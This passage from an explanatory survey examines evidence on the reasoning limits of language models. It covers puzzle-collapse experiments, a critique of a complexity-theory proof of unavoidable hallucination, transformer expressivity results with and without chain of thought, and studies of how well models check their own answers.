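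The design makes a collapse fairly easy to find. Utsho and colleagues define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, but even a curve that falls gently has such a point. They describe level five in advance as beyond the capacity of typical reasoning models, so failure there is partly a result of how they set the levels. They also record a "collapse" when the validator cannot read an answer or the model runs out of tokens, though either can happen without the reasoning breaking down. They warn that the results do not show that models "stop reasoning".

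Even the newest of these models date from late 2025. On Blocks World, one of them does far better than Apple's models, which collapsed at around 30 blocks or earlier. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a series of 12 problems whose best solutions have costs, normally counted in actions, between 36 and 666. Gemini 3 Pro found a valid solution to all 12 and the best one to seven. LAMA, a conventional planning program, found no solution to the seven largest. (How much this says about unaided reasoning depends on whether the model could run code.)

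In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested models from late 2026 on a related puzzle, a four-by-four board of numbered tiles with one gap. Many of the boards also had some blocked cells. Each model had to return the whole list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback. The columns below group the boards by the length of their shortest solution.

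| Model | Solved, 10 to 40 moves | Solved, 50 or 60 moves | Shortest solution found, 10 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 67.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 64.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 11.7% | 0.8% |

The three strongest models solved every board on all three attempts. On the long boards, Astra's solutions averaged about 126 moves and contained no illegal moves. They were more than twice as long as necessary, although the prompt had asked for the shortest solution. The boards were easier than random ones because Cheng and Ling chose only those that can be solved without moving a tile further from its goal.

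The weaker models mostly failed by submitting legal moves that did not end at the goal. Cheng and Ling classify this as a planning failure rather than an execution failure, but the puzzle can't really separate the two. A move is illegal only if it takes the gap off the board or into a blocked cell, so a model that has lost track of the tiles will still make mostly legal moves and end up in the wrong position.

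### What the shape of the curve shows

A model's accuracy can drop abruptly as puzzles grow even if its error rate per move stays constant. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of Tower of Hanoi moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is 86% with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten, only because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Utsho and colleagues expected a model that truly reasons to get worse gradually, and took an abrupt drop as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but the model in this example has the same ability throughout.

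Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier. At eight disks it failed completely, compared with 18.2% success under normal sampling. Unlucky random choices therefore did not cause the collapse, but the test does not show whether small errors in the model's own probabilities add up in the same way.

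The position of the first mistake is better evidence against a constant error rate. If a model had a constant error rate and an even chance of getting through 50 moves, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 65% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, yet with eight disks the models typically went wrong around move 40 or 50. With 12 disks, Claude sometimes failed before move 50, even though it got past move 100 with ten disks.

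This is odd, because solving a large Tower of Hanoi starts with solving a smaller one. With 12 disks, the first 31 moves just transfer the top five disks to another peg, and the first 63 transfer the top six. So the model made mistakes in work it could do well when the whole puzzle was smaller. Self-conditioning cannot explain the first wrong move in a list unless the model had already made errors in its chain of thought.

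The models may have written shorter chains of thought and made early mistakes because they stopped working through the moves. Lawsen reports that on large puzzles they tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list. If so, the models did reason less in that limited sense, but this would be a habit that training could change and would not show that the puzzle was beyond them. Accuracy curves alone can't settle this. It would help to compare the same opening moves in puzzles of different sizes, with and without an instruction to write down every position.

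## Does complexity theory prove that some tasks are out of a model's reach?

A proof might show that a task is beyond every language model, which counting failures on puzzles can't do. In July 2025, Varin Sikka and his father Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys, released *Hallucination Stations*, a paper that attempts such a proof. It uses complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory a task needs grow with its size. The proof fails, mainly because it treats the computation for one token as the computation for a whole answer. Other researchers have proved limits, but these mostly apply either to models that answer without a chain of thought or to every computer.

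### The budget argument

When a transformer reads a text of N tokens, attention compares every token with the others, which makes about N² comparisons. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, so each comparison takes about d operations, and the total is about N²d. Sikka and Sikka treat this total as the amount of computation available to the model for the task. It depends on the prompt's length but not its difficulty. When they gave the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts of 17 tokens, it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or contained an equation to solve.

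Sikka and Sikka argue that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than the budget allows. To show that such tasks exist, they cite the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Under this theorem, computers given sufficiently more time can solve yes-or-no problems that they cannot solve with less. For example, some problems take about n³ steps and cannot be solved in n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of cubic or higher complexity. In their view, a second agent checking the answer will generally fail too, because it has the same kind of budget.

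One of their examples is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, the product has n² entries. The usual method needs n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in all.

Their example for verification is the travelling-salesperson problem of finding the shortest round trip through n cities. Without shortcuts, checking that a proposed route is the shortest means comparing it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or roughly 10¹⁷ for 20 cities. They expect similar difficulty with delivery routes, airline crew schedules and software verification.

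### One token is not a whole answer

The N²d formula describes one pass through the model, which produces one token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. On the programmers' forum Lobsters, a commenter called hwayne likens treating the formula as a limit on the whole answer to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, even though it can use many cycles.

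Suppose a reasoning model gets a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes 100,000 more. Software normally stores earlier results, so the model only has to compare each new token with the tokens before it, an average of 51,000. That makes 5.1 billion comparisons, about 5,000 times N², which is one million for this prompt. The prompt does not determine how long the response will be, so it does not determine the amount of computation either.

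The formula is also a poor estimate of a single pass over a short prompt. Llama-3.2-3B represents each token with 3,072 numbers, so for 17 tokens N²d is less than 900,000 operations. The measured figure is over 100,000 times as large, because nearly all the work is multiplying by the model's 3.2 billion weights. This doesn't affect the argument, which only requires some fixed number of operations per pass, but it makes comparisons with N²d rather arbitrary.

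Even on the paper's own terms, the matrix example doesn't work. Two n-by-n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has a length N of at least 2n² tokens. For n = 100, N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 4 × 10⁸, even before multiplying by d. The matrix multiplication takes only n³ = 10⁶ steps. Larger matrices widen the gap, since N² is at least 4n⁴. A prompt could describe huge matrices by a short rule, but Sikka and Sikka don't analyse that case. They say that a model will fail once the matrices' dimensions exceed the size of its vocabulary, but vocabulary size isn't in their formula.

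The comparison shows only that a model has enough operations to multiply matrices in one pass. To do so, the model would also have to perform the right operations in the right order.

Another of their examples is the task of listing every string of k tokens from a given set of n. With two tokens and k = 40, there are about a trillion strings, and no model will write them all because the answer is too long. But the computation grows along with the list, since each string requires at least one more pass. The number of strings is nᵏ, which is 1,024 for two tokens and k = 10, though Sikka and Sikka say that a model could not even give this number.

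The time-hierarchy theorem is sound, but it doesn't prove that some tasks are out of a model's reach. It proves that for certain problems, no method that stays within a given time limit gets every case right. It does not prove that such a method fails on a particular prompt, or that matrix multiplication is one of those problems. The theorem also applies to all computers. A laptop can't solve those problems within the limit either, but it can keep running past the limit, and a model can do the same by writing more.

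### Checking can be easier than solving

The claim about the second agent assumes that checking an answer takes at least as much work as finding it, which hwayne says confuses solving time with verification time. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample to that assumption.

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast test for matrix products in the 1970s. Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two results must be equal. The test takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³.

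For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the agent writes 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). The agent's matrix times r is (41, 94), so the test exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides would be (19, 43) and the test would miss the error. A wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent tests with probability at most about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take 60 million multiplications, while computing the product in the usual way takes a billion.

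The travelling-salesperson problem is a better choice, because proving that no shorter route exists is hard. (Checking that a route is shorter than 1,000 km takes only a few additions.) But the Held-Karp algorithm, from 1962, can prove that a route is the shortest without going through 10¹⁷ routes. It records the shortest route through each group of cities for each possible final city, and builds the records for large groups from those for smaller ones. It needs about n² × 2ⁿ operations for n cities, which is 4 × 10⁸ for 20 cities. It is exact and uses none of the heuristics, approximations or precomputed bounds that Sikka and Sikka exclude.

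A prompt with the 190 distances between 20 cities might have 500 tokens. With d = 4,096, N²d is about 10⁹, which is more than Held-Karp needs. Adding cities reverses the comparison. For 40 cities, Held-Karp needs almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, far more than N²d for any sensible way of writing the distances.

None of this shows that language models are good at checking answers. The budget argument does not settle that question, so experiments are needed to answer it.

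### Tasks that outgrow any budget

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape their theorem, though they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They argue that each basic operation of a reasoning model still has the same complexity, but this again confuses producing a token with producing an answer. They also argue, correctly, that models get far too few tokens for many complex tasks.

Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices the usual way takes a million multiplications. A model that wrote out each one in five tokens would need five million tokens, but the context windows that Sikka and Sikka mention hold about one million. A model could perhaps do several steps per token, but large enough matrices would still exceed the window. People working with pen and paper face the same kind of limit. An ordinary computer multiplies 100-by-100 matrices in a fraction of a second, so a model that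 can run a short program avoids the problem.

Other tasks are impractical for computers too. Held-Karp needs about 4 × 10²¹ operations to find the shortest route through 60 cities, which would take around 130 years at a trillion operations per second. Better programs solve many larger cases by ruling out most routes early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, even if a model has tools.

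Sikka and Sikka also point out that one can always write a prompt that demands more operations than a given model will perform, but this is true of any machine that has to stop after a fixed time. They accept that several models working together can do more than one model can. That is hard to reconcile with a theorem meant to cover agents, since an agent already consists of repeated calls to a model, and later calls can build on earlier ones.

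In public, Vishal Sikka has drawn broader conclusions. "There is no way they can be reliable," he said of AI agents in an interview with *Wired*, which Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* also covered. Sikka agreed with the interviewer that agents should not run nuclear power plants. That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because most decisions in a power plant need nothing like exponential computation, and a model's reliability on them depends on how often it makes mistakes. In September, Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026) reported that Sikka had also rejected warnings about human extinction, but the complexity of matrix multiplication has no obvious bearing on that question.

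### What one pass through a model cannot do

A single pass is limited by its fixed number of layers, or rounds of attention. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers, which is a problem when one step needs the result of another.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit of this kind for a model with one layer. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to find that John's mother is Helen before it can look up Helen's profession. Mathematicians call this function composition.

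In the proof, the information is split among three people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends "Helen". Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she has to describe the whole list of professions. If there are n possible professions, this takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell them apart.

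A single attention layer is in much the same position. To answer, it adds up contributions from all the tokens in the prompt, and the part that comes from the list of professions plays the role of Faye's message. The layer has H "heads", which perform attention in parallel. If each returns d numbers with a precision of p bits, the message contains H(d + 1)p bits. Suppose this falls short of n log₂ n by R bits. Then, for random lists and questions, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

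R / (3n log₂ n).

A layer with 32 heads that each return 128 numbers of 16 bits can pass on 66,048 bits, enough for a full list of about 5,300 people. A full list of 10,000 people needs about 132,900 bits, so the layer must give a wrong answer at least 17% of the time. The minimum error rate given by this formula never rises above one third, however long the list gets.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this proof breaks down for models with more than one layer, and real models have dozens. An early layer can bring "Helen" to the question's position, and a later one can look up her profession. A short chain of thought also helps, because once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", only one lookup remains. But Peng and colleagues also proved that, for long enough sequences of lookups, the chain of thought a one-layer model needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

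For models with several layers, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit that does not depend on an unproved conjecture. They considered a sequence of L lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before, and showed that a model with L layers cannot perform it on a prompt of n tokens if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

With one more layer, even a fairly small model can perform the task, and so can a one-layer model with L steps of chain of thought. This separation is striking in theory but has no practical force. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, and a million to the power of 1/256 is about 1.06, so with a million-token prompt the theorem excludes only models in which H, d and p are all 1. The prompt would need 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens for the theorem to exclude a two-layer model with H × d × p = 1,000.

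These limits don't apply to ordinary computers or to people who can consult the lists, because both can look up one fact and then use it to find the next. A model that can search the lists with a tool can do the same.

A more general result covers whole transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by certain circuits of simple gates, including "majority" gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The circuit may have more gates for longer inputs, but the longest path through it must stay the same length. The result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With constant precision, the model is restricted to an even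 smaller class, which excludes taking a majority vote among arbitrarily many inputs.

Problems thought to lie outside TC⁰ include following a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps, deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets, and solving systems of linear equations. This is unproven because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), though most experts believe it is. Peng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering memory instead of depth. The memory needed for a pass through a model grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, and by widely accepted conjectures this is too little for the street-network problem.

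These results concern arbitrarily long inputs, so they can't be used to predict how many swaps it will take for a given model to lose track of the ball. Peng and colleagues describe complexity results of this sort as "mere warnings". The limit doesn't apply to an ordinary computer because it can repeat a step as often as the input requires.

### How a chain of thought lifts the limit

A model can do the same by writing down intermediate results. In the game with the cups, it can write the ball's position after each swap. The next token then depends only on the last position and the next swap, however long the list is.

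In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds. The table gives their results, along with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for an input of n tokens.

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
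| In proportion to n | The cups and all similar tasks with a fixed number of states, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is only about 20, so it isn't surprising that such a short chain of thought adds little.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the new symbol and the direction of the next move. A transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up the past moves to find that position, uses attention to find the step when the machine was last there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote then. So t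 tokens are enough to imitate t steps.

This contradicts the claim that cubic tasks are out of reach. If a computation takes n³ steps on a Turing machine, a suitable transformer can carry it out with about n³ tokens. But Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a transformer with a chain of thought of t tokens cannot solve a problem that takes a Turing machine more than about t² + n² steps. This bound is a sound version of the budget argument that counts the whole response and lets the budget grow with the length of the chain of thought.

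The positive results rely on generous assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual design, and they choose weights that make the construction work. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof extends the last row of the table to the form of attention that real models use. But a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will produce them. Such a proof also assumes that the model makes no mistakes over what may be billions of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for that long is probably impractical.

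With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can in theory solve any problem that an ordinary computer can. Both fail on problems that no algorithm can solve and run out of time on many others. In practice, the transformer needs far more computation, because a large model performs billions of operations to write a token that may stand for one step of a simple program. A model that can run the program avoids most of that computation.

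### A truth designed to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim, that every model must hallucinate, whatever its design, size or training. The proof relies on diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The proof is set in an imagined world where a function f gives the one correct output for every question, and any output that differs from f's counts as a hallucination. Models are trained on examples of questions with their correct outputs. The table below illustrates the proof with three models and three questions.

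| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answers are the opposites of the answers in bold, so model A is wrong about question 1, B about question 2 and C about question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models if a program could generate the list. The list can include every model at every stage of its training, so further training does not help. A computer could work out f by running the relevant model on the question and returning a different answer. If more than two answers are possible, f can differ from the first model's answer on every question, from the second model's on every question after the first, and so on, so that each model is wrong infinitely often.

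The proof is valid, but it defines "truth" so that it contradicts the models' answers. Facts about capitals, birthdays or flight prices are not defined that way, so the proof does not show that a model must get them wrong. It also gives no error rate, unlike the statistical bound of Kalai and colleagues. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, hallucination must be inevitable in the real world too. This follows only in the sense that there is some question the model gets wrong, which people may never ask.

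The same theorem applies to other computer programs that learn from examples. A similar trick works on people, since anyone who has to answer yes or no to "Is your answer to this question no?" will be wrong either way.

Models with tools are a less clear case. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to a model that uses a knowledge base or other outside help, because it then learns about f from something besides training examples. This is right if the knowledge base contains the answers. But a model combined with a calculator and a code interpreter is still a computable system, so one could define a new f that contradicts its answers. This system too could avoid a wrong answer by abstaining, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

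They also list more concrete problems. They note that all current models give each answer in polynomial time and so cannot solve every case of a problem that requires exponential time. One example is deciding which statements are true in Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Extra layers or training data would not change this, and ordinary computers have the same difficulty with large cases. For Boolean satisfiability, the same conclusion depends on the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, and it does not cover small cases like those that GPT-5 Pro solved in the study by Utsho and colleagues.

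### Texts that no prompt can elicit

The results discussed so far concern whether a model can answer correctly. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) asked instead which texts a model can produce at all.

If a model always chooses its most likely next token, each prompt has only one continuation. The model therefore can't produce more texts than there are prompts that it can distinguish. Meyer and colleagues allow prompts made of arbitrary lists of numbers, which include all ordinary prompts and many that no one could type. Suppose a prompt has m positions with d numbers each, all between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish numbers that differ by less than ε. The number of possible outputs is then at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm). With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ texts of length n, so some of them are out of reach once

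n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

If d = 1,000, 2r/ε = 1,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each position in the prompt can account for at most about 600 tokens of output, so five positions can account for at most about 3,000. Beyond that length, each extra token makes the maximum share of texts that are reachable 100,000 times smaller.

To test the prediction, Meyer and colleagues took models with up to 3 billion weights and looked for a prompt that would produce a given text exactly. They adjusted only the numbers in the prompt, not the weights. For each prompt length, the search nearly always succeeded up to a critical length of text, then quickly began to fail. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, this critical length grew almost exactly in proportion to the length of the prompt, as the formula predicts. It was greater for passages from books than for random tokens, presumably because ordinary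 prose is more predictable. Across seven models, the simple formula's estimate of how much text each prompt position could account for was 8 to 20 times too high. With more detailed assumptions about the models, the estimate was still 5 to 11 times too high.

Prompts of ordinary tokens have a stricter limit. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only Vᵐ prompts of m tokens, so they cannot elicit every possible text longer than m tokens. A prompt that elicits one particular string of 1,000 random tokens usually has to be about 1,000 tokens long. The same limit applies to a deterministic computer program, or to a person who follows instructions just as mechanically. It matters little for useful work, which rarely requires a model to produce one exact random string from a short prompt.

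Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit for prompts of any length, under stronger assumptions about how finely a model can distinguish them. They link this limit to models' known difficulty with copying long texts. In their experiment, models trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens copied short strings almost perfectly, but their accuracy dropped abruptly as the strings got longer.

The theorem can't explain that drop. With the numbers from the example above, its limit is a text of more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ tokens, while the experiment used only strings that fit in the models' context windows. A simpler explanation is that the models had not learned a copying method that works beyond the lengths in their training data. An ordinary computer can copy any text that fits in its memory, and a model with a file-copying tool can use it to copy a text without writing the text itself.

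Even for short prompts, a text is "out of reach" only if the model always picks the most likely token. Software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities instead. In that case, Meyer and colleagues' result shows only that no short prompt gives such a text more than a 50% chance of appearing.

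## Can a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Complexity theory does not settle how well a language model can check its own answers, so researchers have tested it. In 2023, telling a model to review its work usually made the work worse. Newer models can improve their results a little by choosing among their own attempts, but they still fail to pick many of the correct answers they have written.

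### Why checking ought to be easier

A Sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes about a minute to check. If language models also found checking easier than solving, a model could write several solutions, check each one and return one that passed. Whether this works depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them.

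Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that the gap can have different sources. It is computational for Sudoku, because checking takes fewer steps than solving. It can also be factual, as when someone can't recall a name but picks it out of a list, or aesthetic, as when a reader recognises good prose without being able to write it.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, doubts that the computational advantage carries over to language models. On this view, a model reconstructs a plausible answer from patterns in its training text, which Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", rather than searching for a solution. The model never does the hour of work that makes a Sudoku hard for a person, and its verdict of "correct" is also just plausible text, no more reliable than the answer itself. Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4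 wrote correct plans for about 30% of problems in the block-stacking puzzle Blocks World. Its score fell sharply when they disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

This argument shows that a model won't necessarily benefit when an answer is easy to check, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. It also fits the models of 2023 better than reasoning models, which can carry out the check in their chain of thought. For example, a model can go through a finished Sudoku row by row, which takes fewer steps than solving the puzzle.

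### GPT-4 marks its own work

Early studies reported large gains from having a model review and revise its answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows results with and without the key over up to two rounds of revision.

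| Test | Model | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| School mathematics | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Common-sense questions | GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| Common-sense questions | GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The gain on the common-sense questions requires almost no skill. Each question has five options, so a program that guessed among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

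Without the key, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its answers to the mathematics questions. When it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. The losses were much smaller for GPT-4-Turbo, the newest model they tested. Across three wordings of the review request, its mathematics score fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after two rounds of review, or one to three questions out of 200.

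Huang and colleagues found two other ways to make self-correction look better than it is. The first is to leave instructions out of the initial prompt and then include them in the request to revise. In a test that involved writing text containing a given set of concepts, revision done this way raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the initial prompt was clearer, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The second is to compare methods that generate different numbers of answers. Several copies of a model that debated a mathematics problem did better than one copy answering once, but a majority vote over the same number of answers did better still. With nine answers, voting scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%.

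Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems whose answers a program can check without error:

- In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.
- In planning, it has to solve Blocks World, either in its usual form or with the names disguised.

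Each test had 100 problems. GPT-4 gave an answer, a checker accepted or rejected it, and after a rejection GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. The checker was either GPT-4 itself or a program that only reported whether the answer was right. In the last column, GPT-4 got the original question again each time, with no feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Program checks fresh attempts |
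|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Blocks World, disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

GPT-4 could often find a right answer within 15 tries (last column), but outside ordinary Blocks World it could not pick out that answer. Most of the benefit came from having many attempts and a reliable checker. Stechly and colleagues also say that more detailed feedback made little difference, but in ordinary Blocks World, accuracy rose from 60% to 87% when the program identified the first mistake in the plan.

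The checking itself failed in different ways. On graph colouring, GPT-4's verdicts were right 72% of the time, but a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76% of the time, because only 118 of the 500 colourings in that test were correct. GPT-4 accepted 4% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval made a colouring, if anything, less likely to be correct. On disguised Blocks World, it rejected 100 of the 103 correct plans.

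GPT-4 was a much better checker in Game of 24, where it accepted 79% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The reason that this didn't help lies in how rare right answers were. If p is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

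With p = 5%, a = 79% and b = 10%, this is about 29%. The real figure may differ, because the acceptance rates come from a set that also included easier puzzles. If the model is wrong 95% of the time, a checker that catches nine errors in ten will still approve more wrong answers than right ones. In ordinary Blocks World, GPT-4 was a somewhat more lenient checker, accepting 85% of right plans and 19% of wrong ones. But 40% of its first plans there were right, and self-checking did help.

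Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 to find when self-correction works. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone is enough in general, though it did work when a model could break its answer into parts and check each one separately. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can ask itself where each one was born. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and after training on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000. They think the bottleneck is getting good feedback rather than using it to revise the answer.

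They also list Game of 24 among the tasks that suit self-correction because its answers are so easy to check. Stechly and colleagues' results show that ease of checking isn't enough, because GPT-4 sometimes correctly worked out that an expression came to 24 and still marked it wrong.

### Eight attempts at a competition problem

Both GPT-4 studies predate reasoning models. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, on 86 problems from the mathematics competition AIME. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one. All the answers are whole numbers, so there was no doubt about which were right.

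GPT-5.4-mini had at least one correct answer among its eight on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of its "headroom". If this means the distance between the accuracy of a single attempt, x, and the accuracy of a perfect chooser, then

(41.9 − x) / (54.7 − x) = 0.36,

which gives x ≈ 35%. Choosing for itself therefore seems to have raised the model's accuracy by about 7 points out of a possible 20. Its judgement was well short of perfect but better than picking at random. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. Majority voting did not close the gap, because the answers to these problems were too scattered.

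An outside model stronger than the generator improved on the generator's own choice by 3.5 points, while a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. On 86 problems, these are differences of only three and two problems, which could easily be luck.

Jain's claim that the gap widens with ability is also weakly supported. The model that was better at solving problems had the larger gap in percentage points, but this compares only two models, from different companies. The gap also could not keep widening indefinitely, because a model that solved every problem on every attempt would always choose a right answer and so have no gap.

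The largest comparison of this kind is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often an answer is right if the checker has accepted it than if nobody has checked it. The benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. Training for reasoning made this contrast sharper. It improved models as checkers of other families' work, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. (Why models are lenient with their own text is a separate question.)

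Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate check adds little for reasoning models because these models already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which benefited more from a separate check. If this is right, a small gain from self-checking doesn't mean that a model is bad at it. The remaining errors got past the first check, and a second check by the same model is likely to miss many of them too. However, the evidence is only a correlation between model families, and a model can write "let me check" without doing a useful check.

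### A small model chooses for a larger one

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, where they changed how a model expresses its verdict. When a model grades a piece of work, software normally takes the most likely score and discards the rest. Suppose the model puts 90% of its probability on a score of 5 and 10% on a 4 for one attempt, and 60% and 40% for another. Both attempts get a 5. Kwok and colleagues instead average the scores, weighted by probability, which gives 4.9 and 4.6, so the first attempt ranks higher. They also use a 20-point scale, repeat each comparison and grade several aspects of the work separately.

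In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In another, it never made that comparison on the real database, and its query was wrong. A model judging on an ordinary five-point scale compared these attempts 100 times. It preferred the correct one 12 times and declared a tie 88 times. With averages on the 20-point scale, the same model preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Settling the ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the method extracted information that the ordinary score had lost.

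Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model from 2025, to choose among stronger models' attempts at two tests of software agents. The table shows their results beside Jain's.

| Test | Who wrote the attempts | Who chose | One attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5.4-mini (8) | The same model | about 35% | 41.9% | 54.7% | 36% |
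| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.5 (5) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three models (1 each) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

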